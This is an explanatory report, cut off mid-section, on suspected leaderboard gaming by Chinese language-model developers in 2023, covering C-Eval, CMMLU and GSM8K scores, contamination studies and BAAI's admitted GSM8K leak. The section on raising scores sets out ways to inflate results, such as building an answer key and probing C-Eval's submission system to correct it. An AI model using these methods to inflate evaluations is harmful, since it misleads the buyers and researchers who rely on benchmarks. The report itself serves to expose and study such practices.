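# Suspected leaderboard gaming (刷榜, shuabang) by Chinese language model developers in 2023

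## What were the Chinese model leaderboards of 2023, and who supplied the scores?

In 2023 Chinese companies, universities and research institutes released dozens of large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions and write prose. The best known is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI. Many of the Chinese developers advertised their models' rank on public tests made up of Chinese exam questions, and some of the models scored higher than GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. Critics suspected that developers had trained their models on the test questions, or on material chosen to resemble them. The Chinese word for this is *shuabang* (刷榜), literally "brushing the rankings", which means raising a product's place on a chart by means that do not improve the product. The term comes from app stores and online shops, where sellers pay for fake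 downloads, orders and reviews to push an item up the list.

The most important test was C-Eval, which researchers mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Tsinghua University released in May 2023. Huang, Bai and colleagues tested eleven models in *C-EVAL*, and only GPT-4 averaged above 60%. The best Chinese model they tested, GLM-130B, scored 44.0%. On 1 June a Chinese model entered C-Eval's public ranking at 62.7%, and on 25 June another entered at 71.1%, ahead of GPT-4.

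### The hundred-model war

The Chinese press called the rush of releases the "hundred-model war" (百模大战). The name had appeared by 3 July in the headline of Xinmin Evening News' *“百模大战”抢滩智慧未来* (2023), ahead of that summer's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. On Friday 7 July, Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, SenseTime and JD.com all released or updated models, according to Longport's *AI Big Models Engage in Fierce Battle!* (2023). TMTPost's *A Brief Competitive Landscape Analysis of Chinese AI Big Models* (2023) lists education companies and financial institutions in the field as well as technology firms.

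Estimates of the number of Chinese models vary. China Daily's *【双语财讯】中国人工智能大模型呈现蓬勃发展态势* (2023) reported a research institute's late-May count of at least 79 models with more than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the usual measure of its size). Caixin's *Year in Review* (2023) cited the consultancy CCID's count of about 130 launches between 2019 and July 2023, 64 of them in the last seven months of that period. TechNode's *Meet China's top six AI unicorns* (2025) put the total at more than 300 by the end of 2023. These counts probably use different definitions of a model, but they all indicate a crowded market.

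A high rank was valuable in this market. According to Caixin, the industry shifted during 2023 from releasing models rapidly to looking for customers. Few customers could have tested a hundred chatbots themselves, and a C-Eval rank was a single number that developers could put in a press release. Investors also had a lot at stake. TechNode reported that by 2024 six of the start-ups were worth more than $1 billion each, including Zhipu AI, Baichuan and 01.AI, which are discussed below.

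### How C-Eval worked

C-Eval has 13,948 four-option multiple-choice questions, so random guessing scores about 25%. The questions cover 52 subjects: seven from middle school, eight from high school, 25 from university and 12 from professional qualifications, such as those for physicians, accountants and tour guides. Nearly four-fifths of the questions are at university or professional level.

Most of the questions come from mock exams and small local exams, often in PDF or Word files. Huang and colleagues avoided national exams such as the college entrance exam, the gaokao, because their questions are all over the web and may well already be in the training data of a model trained on web pages. The presence of a benchmark's test questions or answers in a model's training data, by accident or by design, is usually called contamination.

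Within each subject the researchers divided the questions at random into three parts.

- The development split has five questions per subject, 260 in all, with answers and worked explanations. A tester can put these in front of the real question as examples ("five-shot") or leave them out ("zero-shot").
- The validation split has 1,346 questions with answers, for adjusting a model's settings.
- The test split has 12,342 questions, and the official score comes from these alone. Anyone can download the questions, but the C-Eval team keeps the answers.

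One of the development questions, from high school chemistry, gives a fair idea of the harder material. At 25 °C someone mixes a strong acid of pH 2 with a strong alkali of pH 13, and the mixture has a pH of 11. What was the ratio of acid to alkali by volume: 11:1, 9:1, 1:11 or 1:9? The alkali has 0.1 moles of hydroxide ions per litre, the acid 0.01 moles of hydrogen ions, and the mixture 0.001 moles of hydroxide. With *x* litres of acid and *y* of alkali,

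(0.1*y* − 0.01*x*) / (*x* + *y*) = 0.001,

which gives *x*:*y* = 9:1, option B. All that counts for the score is the letter B. A model that had met the question before would earn the same mark as one that did the algebra.

The team also scores eight mathematics, physics and chemistry subjects, including high school chemistry, separately as C-Eval Hard. In the first round of tests, GPT-4 scored 53.3% on C-Eval Hard without examples and 54.9% with five. Most other models scored close to the level expected from guessing.

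To get a C-Eval score, a developer runs its own model on the test questions and records the chosen letters in a file, listed by subject and question number as the project page specifies. It uploads the file to the C-Eval website, which compares the letters with a hidden answer key and returns the accuracy. The C-Eval team doesn't need to see the model, and the file doesn't show how the answers were produced. Such a result is a self-submitted score. It stayed private unless the developer asked for a place on the public ranking, so a developer could see its score before deciding whether to publish it.

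In 2023, the system hid the answers and let developers decide whether to publish their scores. According to a November 2025 copy of C-Eval's submission page, users may submit five times a day and keep ten results on record, and must fill in a separate form to make results public. The limit on submissions may have been introduced after the 2023 scores.

Developers had little need to use attempts to estimate their test scores, because they could run their models on the validation questions, whose answers are public. Huang and colleagues found that validation results were close to test results. GPT-4, given no examples, scored 66.7% on the validation questions and 66.4% on the test.

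### CMMLU and GSM8K

The first version of Li's *CMMLU* (2023) went online on 15 June, a month after C-Eval. The benchmark has about 11,500 multiple-choice questions on 67 topics. Besides school and university subjects, it covers some that no standard exam does, such as Chinese food culture, and others close to daily life, such as the rules of the road. Li, Zhang and colleagues ran the tests in *CMMLU* (2024) themselves. GPT-4 averaged 71% and ChatGPT 55.5%, while most other models scored below 60%, the usual pass mark in Chinese exams.

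CMMLU's test answers were public, unlike C-Eval's. Li and colleagues advertised this as an advantage, since anyone could evaluate a model freely. The project's own description, in a copy from May 2024 at Ecosyste.ms' *CMMLU*, includes a sample line from the data files with the question, the four options and the correct letter. Developers could therefore score their own models in-house. A program gathering web pages for training data could also collect the questions with their answers, although Li and colleagues had tried to make it less likely that models already knew the material by taking most of it from PDFs.

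The developer of an open model could propose a new CMMLU entry on the project's page. If the public couldn't yet use the model, the developer had to send in its test code, and the CMMLU team promised to verify the result before listing it. From 16 December 2023, most of a year into the hundred-model war, the team also checked these unreleased models for contamination and for a basic ability to follow instructions.

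GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths word problems in English, with separate training and test parts. Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released it in 2021, and Chinese developers often reported GSM8K scores alongside those for the Chinese exams. One of these developers, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), admitted in the model card *AquilaChat2-34B* that its training data contained GSM8K's 1,319 test problems.

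### The ranking in July 2023

*Leaderboard*, a copy of C-Eval's public ranking from about 20 July 2023, has 32 entries. An asterisk marks the ones that the C-Eval team ran itself. There are eleven of these, all from 15 May: GPT-4, ChatGPT, two versions of Claude (from the American company Anthropic) and seven models that anyone could download. The other 21 scores came from uploads. A selection, in per cent:

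| Place | Model | Developer | Source of the answers | Date | Average | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ChatGLM2 | Tsinghua and Zhipu AI | upload | 25 June | 71.1 | 50.0 |
| 2 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | C-Eval team | 15 May | 68.7 | 54.9 |
| 3 | SenseChat | SenseTime | upload | 20 June | 66.1 | 45.1 |
| 4 | AiLMe-100B | APUS | upload | 19 July | 65.2 | 55.3 |
| 5 | InternLM | SenseTime and Shanghai AI Laboratory | upload | 1 June | 62.7 | 46.0 |
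| 8 | ChatGPT | OpenAI | C-Eval team | 15 May | 54.4 | 41.4 |
| 12 | Baichuan-13B | Baichuan | upload | 9 July | 53.6 | 36.7 |
| 15 | ChatGLM2-6B | Tsinghua and Zhipu AI | upload | 24 June | 51.7 | 37.1 |
| 23 | GLM-130B | Tsinghua | C-Eval team | 15 May | 44.0 | 30.7 |
| 28 | ChatGLM-6B | Tsinghua and Zhipu AI | C-Eval team | 15 May | 38.9 | 29.2 |

The highest Chinese score that the C-Eval team produced itself is GLM-130B's 44.0, in 23rd place. Every Chinese score above it is based on an uploaded file.

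That isn't evidence of cheating. In May, Huang and colleagues could test only models with downloadable weights or an open interface. They wrote that the commercial models of Baidu, Alibaba and iFlytek might be strong, but they lacked permission to evaluate them and publish the results, and hoped that developers would submit scores themselves. Some of the jump in June was bound to happen once developers of closed models did so.

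The small models are harder to explain this way. ChatGLM-6B scored 38.9 in the team's run in May, and its successor ChatGLM2-6B, also with about six billion parameters, entered at 51.7 less than six weeks later. Huang and colleagues had just argued against the idea that models of around ten billion parameters could match ChatGPT, because such models fell well behind it on difficult questions. By mid-July, Baichuan-13B and the smaller InternLM-7B were within two points of ChatGPT on those questions. Either better training or practice on exam questions could explain these gains, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

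ChatGLM2's lead over GPT-4 looks fairly ordinary. It was ahead in the humanities (73.7 against 64.5) and the social sciences (81.6 against 77.6), but behind in science and engineering, and almost five points behind on the Hard subset. This is roughly what one would expect from a model trained on a lot of text about Chinese history, law and politics. In the May tests, GLM-130B had already come within about a point of ChatGPT in the humanities while trailing it by twelve in science and engineering.

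AiLMe-100B, from the mobile software company APUS, averaged 3.5 points below GPT-4 yet scored higher on the Hard subset, 55.3 to 54.9. The 0.4-point lead means little, but the small drop from the model's average to its Hard score is unusual. The drop was 9.9 points, compared with 12.7 to 21.1 for the rest of the top ten. That would be a good reason to have somebody else run the model, but C-Eval's rules did not require an independent run.

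### The highest claims of autumn 2023

By the autumn, GPT-4's 68.7 was no longer hard to beat. In early November the start-up 01.AI released Yi-34B with a comparison table that listed its scores as 81.4 on C-Eval and 83.7 on CMMLU. In a later model card, *Yi 9B*, the company said that Yi-34B had ranked first among all existing open-source models, in English and Chinese, on various benchmarks including C-Eval. This is a narrower claim than first place overall, but 01.AI listed Claude, which is not open-source, among the open-source models it had beaten.

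CMMLU's ranking followed the same pattern. In the May 2024 copy at Ecosyste.ms, GPT-4 is only eighth among the publicly available models when each is given five examples per question. Six unreleased models also scored higher than GPT-4. FanFan-1.5B, which is very small to judge by its name, is further down the unreleased list with 66.5, eleven points above ChatGPT.

The most extreme score is the 98.5 on C-Eval that an online aggregator of benchmark results lists for BAAI's Aquila2-34B, dated 25 October 2023. A model with that score would miss fewer than 200 of the 12,342 test questions. The top score in LLM Stats' 2026 list, *C-Eval*, is 93.3, for Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus.

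BAAI itself doesn't seem to have claimed the aggregator's C-Eval score of 98.5. On the same day, 25 October, it announced version 1.2 of the chat model built on Aquila2-34B, and in the model card it claimed only that the model was close to or above GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, in a subjective evaluation. That would be a strangely modest claim for a model with a nearly perfect exam score. *Aquila2 Technical Report* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists C-Eval among its exam benchmarks but has no row for it in the main results table. It reports 73.1 for Aquila2-34B on CMMLU, a similar exam, which is less than three points above Alibaba's much smaller Qwen-14B, and its discussion describes the models' C-Eval results as close. The table released with Yi-34B gives Aquila-34B 63.1 on C-Eval, some 35 points below the aggregator's figure. The 98.5 may come from a real upload,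 by BAAI or someone else, or from an error in the aggregator's data. Either way, it is the aggregator's number and a poor guide to what the model could do.

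## How can a benchmark score rise without a better model?

The most direct way to raise a score is to train the model on the test questions together with their answers. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) did this to Llama 2, an open model from the American company Meta, in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*. The 13-billion-parameter version's score rose from 54.8% to 100% on MMLU, an English multiple-choice benchmark in 57 subjects that C-Eval closely resembles, and from 28.7% to 100% on GSM8K.

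The training text doesn't have to match the test word for word. When Yang and colleagues trained the same model on a version of MMLU with both the questions and the options reworded, it still scored 85.9% on the original. When they trained it on a Chinese translation, it scored 80.9%. The rewording can be as slight as changing "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" to "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". Developers usually look for contamination by searching their training data for long runs of text that also occur in the test, and this search misses such paraphrases. A developer could run the check in good faith, find nothing, and still have most of a test in its data.

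C-Eval hides its answer key, so developers can't simply train on it, whereas the answers to CMMLU and GSM8K were public. But according to Huang and colleagues, all but around 2,000 of C-Eval's questions were freely available online. Most came from mock exams, which are meant for practice, so many of the originals probably include answers. *CLEVA* (2023), a paper on another Chinese evaluation platform, rates the risk of accidental contamination as high even when a benchmark hides its answers, because the tests are small and the training collections are enormous.

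### The arithmetic of memorisation

Suppose that a model has memorised the correct answers to a share *f* of the questions and answers the rest with its ordinary accuracy *a*. Its score is then

*S* = *f* + (1 − *f*)*a*, which rearranges to *f* = (*S* − *a*) / (1 − *a*).

Take the aggregator's figure of 98.5% for Aquila2-34B. A model as good as GPT-4, with an ordinary accuracy of 68.7%, would need

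*f* = (0.985 − 0.687) / (1 − 0.687) ≈ 0.95,

or about 11,750 of the 12,342 test answers. Stray copies of a few exams in the training data couldn't produce that.

Smaller gains require far less memorisation. A model that scored 54.4%, as ChatGPT did, would match GPT-4's score by memorising 31% of the answers. If memorisation caused the rise from ChatGLM-6B's 38.9% to its successor's 51.7%, 21% of the answers would have been enough.

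The formula assumes that the memorised questions are a random sample of the test. If the model had memorised only questions it would otherwise get wrong, each one would add a full mark, and the GPT-4-level model would need to memorise only 29.8% of the test to reach 98.5%. If it had memorised mostly questions it could already answer, it would need more than 95%. The second case seems more likely for accidental contamination, because the questions that appear most often on the web are probably standard ones.

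### Making an answer key

C-Eval withholds the official answers to its test questions, but a developer can download the questions, have people or a stronger model answer them, and train on the results. At two minutes a question, one person would need about 410 hours, or ten weeks of work, to answer the whole test.

The accuracy of the home-made answer key limits the score. If a share *q* of its answers are right, the formula becomes *S* = *fq* + (1 − *f*)*a*. With GPT-4 as the source, *q* is about 0.687, so even a weak model that memorised the entire key would score about 68.7%, level with GPT-4. Copying GPT-4 therefore wouldn't by itself explain the scores above 80% that developers reported in the autumn. Those scores would require either a better model or more accurate answers, from people or from the original exam papers.

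A developer could use the submission system to correct such a key. C-Eval returns a separate accuracy for each subject, so the developer could change one answer in each of the 52 subjects and see which scores move. The 2025 rules allow five submissions a day, which would be enough to test 260 answers.

If nobody else could run a model, a dishonest developer could submit the answer key as the model's answers without training the model on it. This is riskier with an open model, because anyone can download it and repeat the test. The developer would have to train the model on the answers instead.

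### Training on exam-like material

A developer can also train on in-domain data, meaning text that closely resembles the test but doesn't necessarily contain it. For C-Eval, that means textbook exercises, past papers and practice questions with worked solutions. Keeping the test answers secret doesn't prevent this, because the training material includes its own answers.

*Skywork* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), the Chinese internet company Kunlun's October report on its 13-billion-parameter model, describes a test of how much training on exercises can raise a benchmark score. The researchers took an early checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model, that had been trained on 0.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text. They then trained it on one billion more tokens, a five-hundredth of that amount, all from a collection of exercises and solutions that ranged from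 primary school to graduate level and included national exam questions.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| C-Eval (%) | 28.3 | 50.8 |
| GSM8K (%) | 6.9 | 40.7 |
| Loss on English web text | 1.86 | 2.09 |
| Loss on Chinese web text | 2.08 | 2.21 |

The checkpoint started just above the 25% expected from guessing on C-Eval. Afterwards it could beat Kunlun's own model trained on three trillion tokens without exam material. But it had become worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by language modelling loss, where lower is better. If Kunlun used the standard units, the rise in loss on English text means that the model assigned the correct next token about a fifth less probability than before, on a geometric average.

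It's hard to say how much of the C-Eval gain came from memorization. A large collection of Chinese exam exercises may well contain some of C-Eval's questions or close variants of them. The model may also have learned how to answer multiple-choice questions, which a weak checkpoint often can't do reliably.

Kunlun used the same material less intensively to train the model it released. The last stage of training covered about 130 billion tokens, and roughly a fifth of them came from the exercise collection. Accuracy rose from 40.4% to 66.0% on the civil service exam and from 15.8% to 36.8% on college physics, but fell from 52.7% to 47.3% on college economics. The physics figures are consistent with three and then seven correct answers out of 19, so results for single subjects are weak evidence.

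A second Chinese company, OrionStar, deliberately trained a model on text closer to the test questions. It had removed texts similar to the questions in the main benchmarks before training its 14-billion-parameter model. *Orion-14B* (2024) describes an experiment in which the company put those texts back, except for exact copies of test questions, and mixed them with ordinary data for another 200 billion tokens of training. C-Eval rose from 72.9% to 92.7%, CMMLU from 70.6% to 82.9% and MMLU from 69.9% to 85.4%. A fairly small model could therefore beat GPT-4 on C-Eval by more than 20 points without training on exact copies of the test questions. OrionStar presented this as a warning about leaderboards and labelled the result a separate "Exam" model.

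### What the extra marks cost

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, ran the broadest of these experiments that November. They took four open models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters and trained them further on benchmark material, in four increasingly severe steps. They began with MMLU's practice set, which consists of questions from other English benchmarks. Next they added the training sets of every benchmark in the study, then the exact instructions and examples that testers put before each question, and finally the test sets themselves. They included the last step only for reference, as something that should never happen.

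Their results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 are shown below, in per cent, next to those of a model nine times its size that had no such training. HellaSwag tests common sense in English, and C3 tests understanding of Chinese dialogues.

| Model and added training | MMLU | HellaSwag | GSM8K | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, none | 43.0 | 55.3 | 13.0 | 37.7 |
| + MMLU practice set | 51.6 | 49.5 | 2.4 | 78.1 |
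| + all training sets | 52.2 | 61.1 | 23.9 | 78.3 |
| + test instructions and examples | 56.0 | 61.2 | 30.2 | 78.6 |
| + test sets | 96.3 | 99.5 | 37.6 | 98.6 |
| LLaMA 65B, none | 64.5 | 64.9 | 48.9 | 71.4 |

The strangest result is in the C3 column, where English practice questions doubled the model's score on a Chinese test and took it past the much larger model. The model probably already understood a fair amount of Chinese and had now learned how to answer multiple-choice questions, since the English questions can't have taught it much Chinese.

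A model doesn't necessarily memorise the test problems in its training data. A Llama 2 model trained on data that included the GSM8K test problems solved only 37.6% of them, whereas Yang and colleagues trained the same model to score 100%. How much a model memorises depends on how it is trained, so finding test questions in a training set doesn't show how much they raised its score.

Zhou and colleagues then checked whether models trained on all the training sets, but no test sets, had become worse at three tasks outside the benchmark material. Llama 2's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 68.2% to 61.0%. Its score for summarising articles, which measures overlap with a reference summary, fell from 8.67 to 0.25. Its score on programming problems, with ten attempts allowed at each, fell from 26.8% to 8.5%. The smallest model they tested declined very little, and improved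 slightly at programming.

Ordinary training in following instructions was enough to repair some of the damage. The model's summaries became almost as good as those of a Llama 2 that had received the same instruction training but no benchmark data (8.55 against 8.64), but its programming score was still well below that model's (20.7% against 28.7%).

These losses probably overstate the harm to a careful developer's model. Zhou and colleagues trained only on benchmark data, and they warned that mixing it into a full training run might give different results. OrionStar mixed it with ordinary text, and its exam model hardly got worse at predicting new web pages, with its loss rising from 2.15 to 2.18. Its score for predicting the last word of a passage fell by only 0.3 points. A model can therefore gain 20 points on C-Eval without becoming obviously bad at something else, so a developer can't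 clear itself of suspicion by showing that its model still writes well.

Zhou and colleagues made recommendations to both sides of the leaderboards:

- Developers should search their training data for overlaps with any benchmark they report, typically runs of 13 words, and publish the results along with a more detailed account of what the data contains. They should leave out the benchmarks' training sets too, if possible.
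- Benchmark maintainers should ask for a contamination report with each submission, check their own questions against common training collections, and average the scores over several differently worded prompts.
- Everyone should use a wider range of tests, including basic ones such as text generation, and have people read the output where feasible.

The overlap search is the weak point, as the paraphrasing experiment showed, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that it may miss test material that appears in the training data in different words. The developer also produces both the contamination report and the score it is meant to support.

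### Choosing the best prompt or the best upload

A developer can raise a model's score without further training by testing it in several ways and reporting the best result. In C-Eval's tests, GLM-130B scored 44.0% when it saw only the question, 40.3% when it first saw five solved examples, and 28.8% when those examples also showed step-by-step reasoning. The method for reading off the answer can also matter. Some models reply with a rambling sentence instead of a letter, and for these C-Eval recommended taking whichever of A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability.

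Choosing the format that gives a model its best score can be fair if it is done for every model. C-Eval seems to have done this in its July ranking, which lists GPT-4's score with five examples and GLM-130B's score with none, in each case the higher of the model's two scores. The comparison becomes unfair when a developer tries a dozen formats on its own model and compares the best result with a rival's score from a single format.

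Picking the luckiest of many uploads raises a score much less. On 12,342 questions, chance moves a score of around 60% by about 0.4 points either way (one standard deviation). The best of ten equally good versions would score roughly 0.7 points above their average, or less if they tend to get the same questions wrong. This could swap two neighbouring models in the ranking, but it can't lift a model from 50% to 70%. Hiding the answers prevents neither kind of selection, because developers see their scores before deciding whether to publish.

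### Is exam practice cheating?

Training on exam-like material is easier to defend than training on the test answers. A model that has worked through accountancy exercises should know more accountancy, and customers may want that. Wei and colleagues partly agree, calling such data a form of human knowledge that models have good reason to learn. They note that stronger models now make it cheap to produce, but warn that training on it makes comparisons unfair and can mislead users about how well a model handles tasks it hasn't practised.

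Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tested how much of a score such practice can explain. They call it "training on the test task" and say outright that it is not malpractice. They collected 56 base models, meaning models without the later tuning that turns them into chatbots, and split them at November 2023, around the time when developers' reports began to mention such practices. They then fitted a formula for accuracy *A*:

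*A* = *r* + *α* max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN*.

Here *r* is the score from guessing, *C* is the amount of training computation, and *c* is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing. *N* is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' lead at equal computation. *θ* was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Next they fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks to prepare for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from zero. The older models had gained a lot and the newer ones little, as one would expect if the newer ones had already been trained on similar questions. Models trained with more computation still scored higher, so the fine-tuning hadn't simply pushed every model to the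 same ceiling.

In the usual form of MMLU, the model sees four options and picks a letter. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also ran it without lettered options, measuring the probability the model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question. In that form the newer models' lead almost disappeared. Adding lettered options to two other benchmarks, on which the newer models had no lead, gave them one of 11 to 12 points. The newer models were mostly better at taking multiple-choice tests. This is evidence against the claim that practice adds knowledge and, at least for MMLU, against memorised test questions as the main explanation for the lead.

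One Chinese family in the study, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5, was openly trained on data that included instructions and responses. It clearly outperformed Llama 2 and Pythia, an older family of open research models. After all three were given the same practice, none performed better than the others for the computation used to train it. The newer group also included American models such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, so the practice was not peculiar to China. However, the study used English benchmarks, so it doesn't show how much practice contributed to any particular C-Eval score.

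The results still show why a ranking can mislead even when nobody has broken a rule. Huang and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions as a "simple but good proxy" for advanced abilities that would be useful elsewhere. If one developer has trained its model on such questions and another hasn't, their scores are no longer a good way to compare those abilities. A buyer may mistake a ten-point gap for a better model when a little practice on similar questions might close it.

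## Had Chinese models been trained on test questions?

At least one, BAAI's Aquila2-34B, had been. In a November 2023 note, BAAI explained that all 1,319 of GSM8K's test problems had got into the model's training data through a maths dataset of over 2 million samples, recommended by a team that BAAI had worked with several times. The team had removed duplicates and checked the data's quality, but it hadn't filtered out the test problems. BAAI withdrew its GSM8K results and began to search all two trillion tokens of its training data for other tests. It wrote that it had so far found no test data "such as MMLU and CMMLU".

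BAAI added the note to *Aquila2-34B*'s page on 16 November, according to the page's edit history. The same note is on the chat version's page, where BAAI may have posted it earlier. BAAI didn't mention C-Eval, so the note doesn't rule out training on that benchmark's questions or explain the C-Eval score of 98.5 that an aggregator lists for the model.

BAAI's account is plausible. The test problems made up less than 0.07% of the maths dataset, so someone reading a few samples would almost certainly have missed them. But BAAI described them as "untreated", and a search for the text of the published questions should have found them. *Add Aquila model series which have gsm8k test set contamination* (bpHigh, 2024) proposed the model for a database of contaminated models kept by an academic workshop. The organisers accepted the entry, but its only evidence is BAAI's own note.

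### Kunlun's loss test

In October, Kunlun had published figures that pointed to the same leak. Wei and colleagues measured language modelling loss, which for a text of *T* tokens is

*L* = −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*ₜ,

where *p*ₜ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model usually has a lower loss on a text it has seen, but the loss also depends on how good the model is and how predictable the text is. Wei and colleagues therefore compared each model's loss on three sets of similar problems: GSM8K's training part, its test part, and imitations written by GPT-4. A model that had seen none of them should have about the same loss on all three.

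| Model | Training part | Test part | GPT-4's imitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 0.42 | 1.03 | 1.14 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 0.72 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| Aquila2-34B | 0.39 | 0.78 | 1.29 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.33 |
| Skywork-13B | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

Meta's LLaMA2-13B behaved as expected of a model that hadn't seen the problems. Qwen-14B and Baichuan2-13B had a much lower loss on the training part, but did little better on the test than on the imitations. Wei and colleagues suspected that these two, along with ChatGLM3-6B, Qwen-7B and Aquila2-34B, had trained heavily on the training part or on similar data. Using the training part this way is legitimate, since it is public for that purpose.

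Only Aquila2-34B predicted the text of the test problems far better than that of the imitations. The probability it gave to the correct next token had a geometric mean of 46% in the test problems and 28% in the imitations.

Training on the GSM8K training part might explain some of this. People wrote the GSM8K problems, and a model that has picked up their style may have a lower loss on the test than on GPT-4's imitations. But Qwen-14B had presumably picked up the style too, since its loss on the training part was almost as low as Aquila2-34B's, and its loss on the test was only 0.11 below its loss on the imitations, compared with 0.51 for Aquila2-34B. A leaked test explained the difference far better, and BAAI's note confirmed the leak.

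Kunlun was a competitor, and the same report promoted its own model, Skywork-13B. But Kunlun released the data so that others could repeat the test, and Wei and colleagues accused nobody, calling the anomaly "interesting to further study". Their results also probably contain a copying error. The row for Baichuan2-7B is identical to the one for LLaMA-13B, so it isn't evidence about either Baichuan model.

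Skywork's own row shows a weakness of the method. Kunlun had openly trained the model on exercises closely related to GSM8K, yet its three losses are almost equal, and all are well below LLaMA2's. A model can therefore be trained heavily on exam-like problems without any gap appearing between its losses on the three sets.

### Predicting new text

Wei and colleagues also tested how well the models predicted Chinese text published after 1 September 2023, too late to be in most of their training data. They reported perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens.

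Aquila2-34B had an average perplexity of 11.73. ChatGLM3-6B, less than a fifth of its size, did better, with 10.25, as did Baichuan2-7B, Qwen-7B and InternLM-7B. Of the 13 models tested, only Fudan University's MOSS-7B and the mainly English LLaMA2-13B did worse. Skywork-13B came first with 9.42.

This is a reason to doubt that Aquila2-34B's exam scores reflected its general quality, though it doesn't show that the model had seen any test questions. Kunlun chose the texts, and Wei and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison depends on which texts are used. Aquila2-34B was furthest behind ChatGLM3-6B on film reviews (29.09 against 23.48) and nearly level on finance news (5.83 against 5.67), so informal writing may have been part of the problem.

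### C-Eval questions on the web

GSM8K is in English, so a leak there doesn't tell us much about the Chinese exams. For *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2024), Li, Guo and colleagues, a different group from the CMMLU team, searched Bing for each of C-Eval's 1,346 validation questions together with its correct answer. They then checked whether any matching page was in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training data.

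They found close matches for 616 questions (45.8%), and for 547 of these the match included the answer. This was the highest share among the six benchmarks they checked, compared with 29.1% for MMLU. Since C-Eval's splits are random, the share in the official test set is probably similar.

Li and colleagues then compared the models' accuracy on questions they hadn't found with their accuracy on those that were online with the answer (in per cent):

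| Model | Not found online | Online with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 67.2 | 81.2 |
| Qwen-7B | 56.2 | 62.9 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 55.1 | 58.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 47.2 | 46.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 31.4 | 33.6 |

With this many questions, the standard error of each difference is between two and three points. Yi-6B's 14-point advantage is therefore far too large to be due to chance. Qwen-7B's advantage is probably real, but Baichuan2-7B's could be due to chance.

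The questions that people post online may be easier. Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral, is the best check on this because it had little training in Chinese but still scored well above chance. It did no better on the questions that were online than on the others. Llama 2 is a poorer check because it scored barely above chance.

Even if memorisation caused Yi-6B's entire advantage, it would have raised the model's overall score by only about six points, from 67% to 73%. That could change a model's rank, but it is less than half the gap between ChatGPT and GPT-4 on C-Eval. Larger models may gain more, as Li and colleagues found on the English tests. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 11 points higher on ARC, a set of school science questions, when the answers were online, so Western models benefited from leaked questions too.

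The study is limited because a question can be online without being in a particular model's training data. The accuracy figures make it likely that Yi-6B had seen some of the questions in training, but they can't show which ones.

### Reciting maths problems

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, tested 31 models on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of maths problems. They had ChatGPT reword the problems three times and measured how much better each model predicted the originals than the reworded versions. In one test, they cut off each problem and its solution at five random points and checked whether the model reproduced the next five tokens exactly.

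A model might get 38.47% of these continuations right for the original problems and 21.52% for the reworded ones, a relative drop of 44%. Xu and colleagues calculated this drop for the training part and the test part, then subtracted one from the other. A large difference suggests that the model has memorized more of the training part than of the test part.

The Aquila2, InternLM-2 and Qwen families had the largest differences, while those of the Llama models and Mistral 7B were close to zero. Xu and colleagues concluded that about half of the 31 models might have used the training problems. One of the researchers, Pengfei Liu, was also affiliated with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped develop InternLM, so the study was not simply an attack on rivals.

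The small Qwen-1.8B model gave the right continuation at all five points in 223 of GSM8K's training problems and 67 of MATH's. It also did so in 25 of MATH's test problems, which may mean the test set leaked. But these were less than 1% of the 3,000 test problems in the sample, and solutions to maths problems often use stock phrases. However, the model may have memorized more problems than it could reproduce word for word.

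To check their method, Xu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 1,000 GSM8K problems, going through them 20 times. They compared how often the model could continue the text of these problems exactly with how often it could do so for 1,000 others. The difference was 4.9 percentage points before the training and 8.4 points after it. Since there was a difference even before the training, a small one is weak evidence that a model was trained on the problems being tested.

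Checking for exact continuations also missed the one leak that a developer had confirmed. GSM8K puts a row of hash signs before each final answer, but Aquila2-34B consistently wrote "The answer is", presumably because it had seen the problems in another format. A model that had memorised the training and test parts equally well would also show no difference between them.

Xu and colleagues stressed that their measure "does not imply cheating". They pointed out that OpenAI had used the training sets of GSM8K and MATH for GPT-4. They objected that many developers didn't disclose such training, and proposed a standard form for reporting it.

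### Shuffling the options

A model that has never seen a multiple-choice question shouldn't strongly prefer one order of its options. Ni, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need*, arranged the four options of each question in all 24 possible orders and compared the probabilities a model gave the resulting texts. If the published order was the most probable, they counted the question as leaked. This would happen by chance for one question in 24, or about 4%. They also looked for any order with an unusually high probability, in case somebody had shuffled the options before training.

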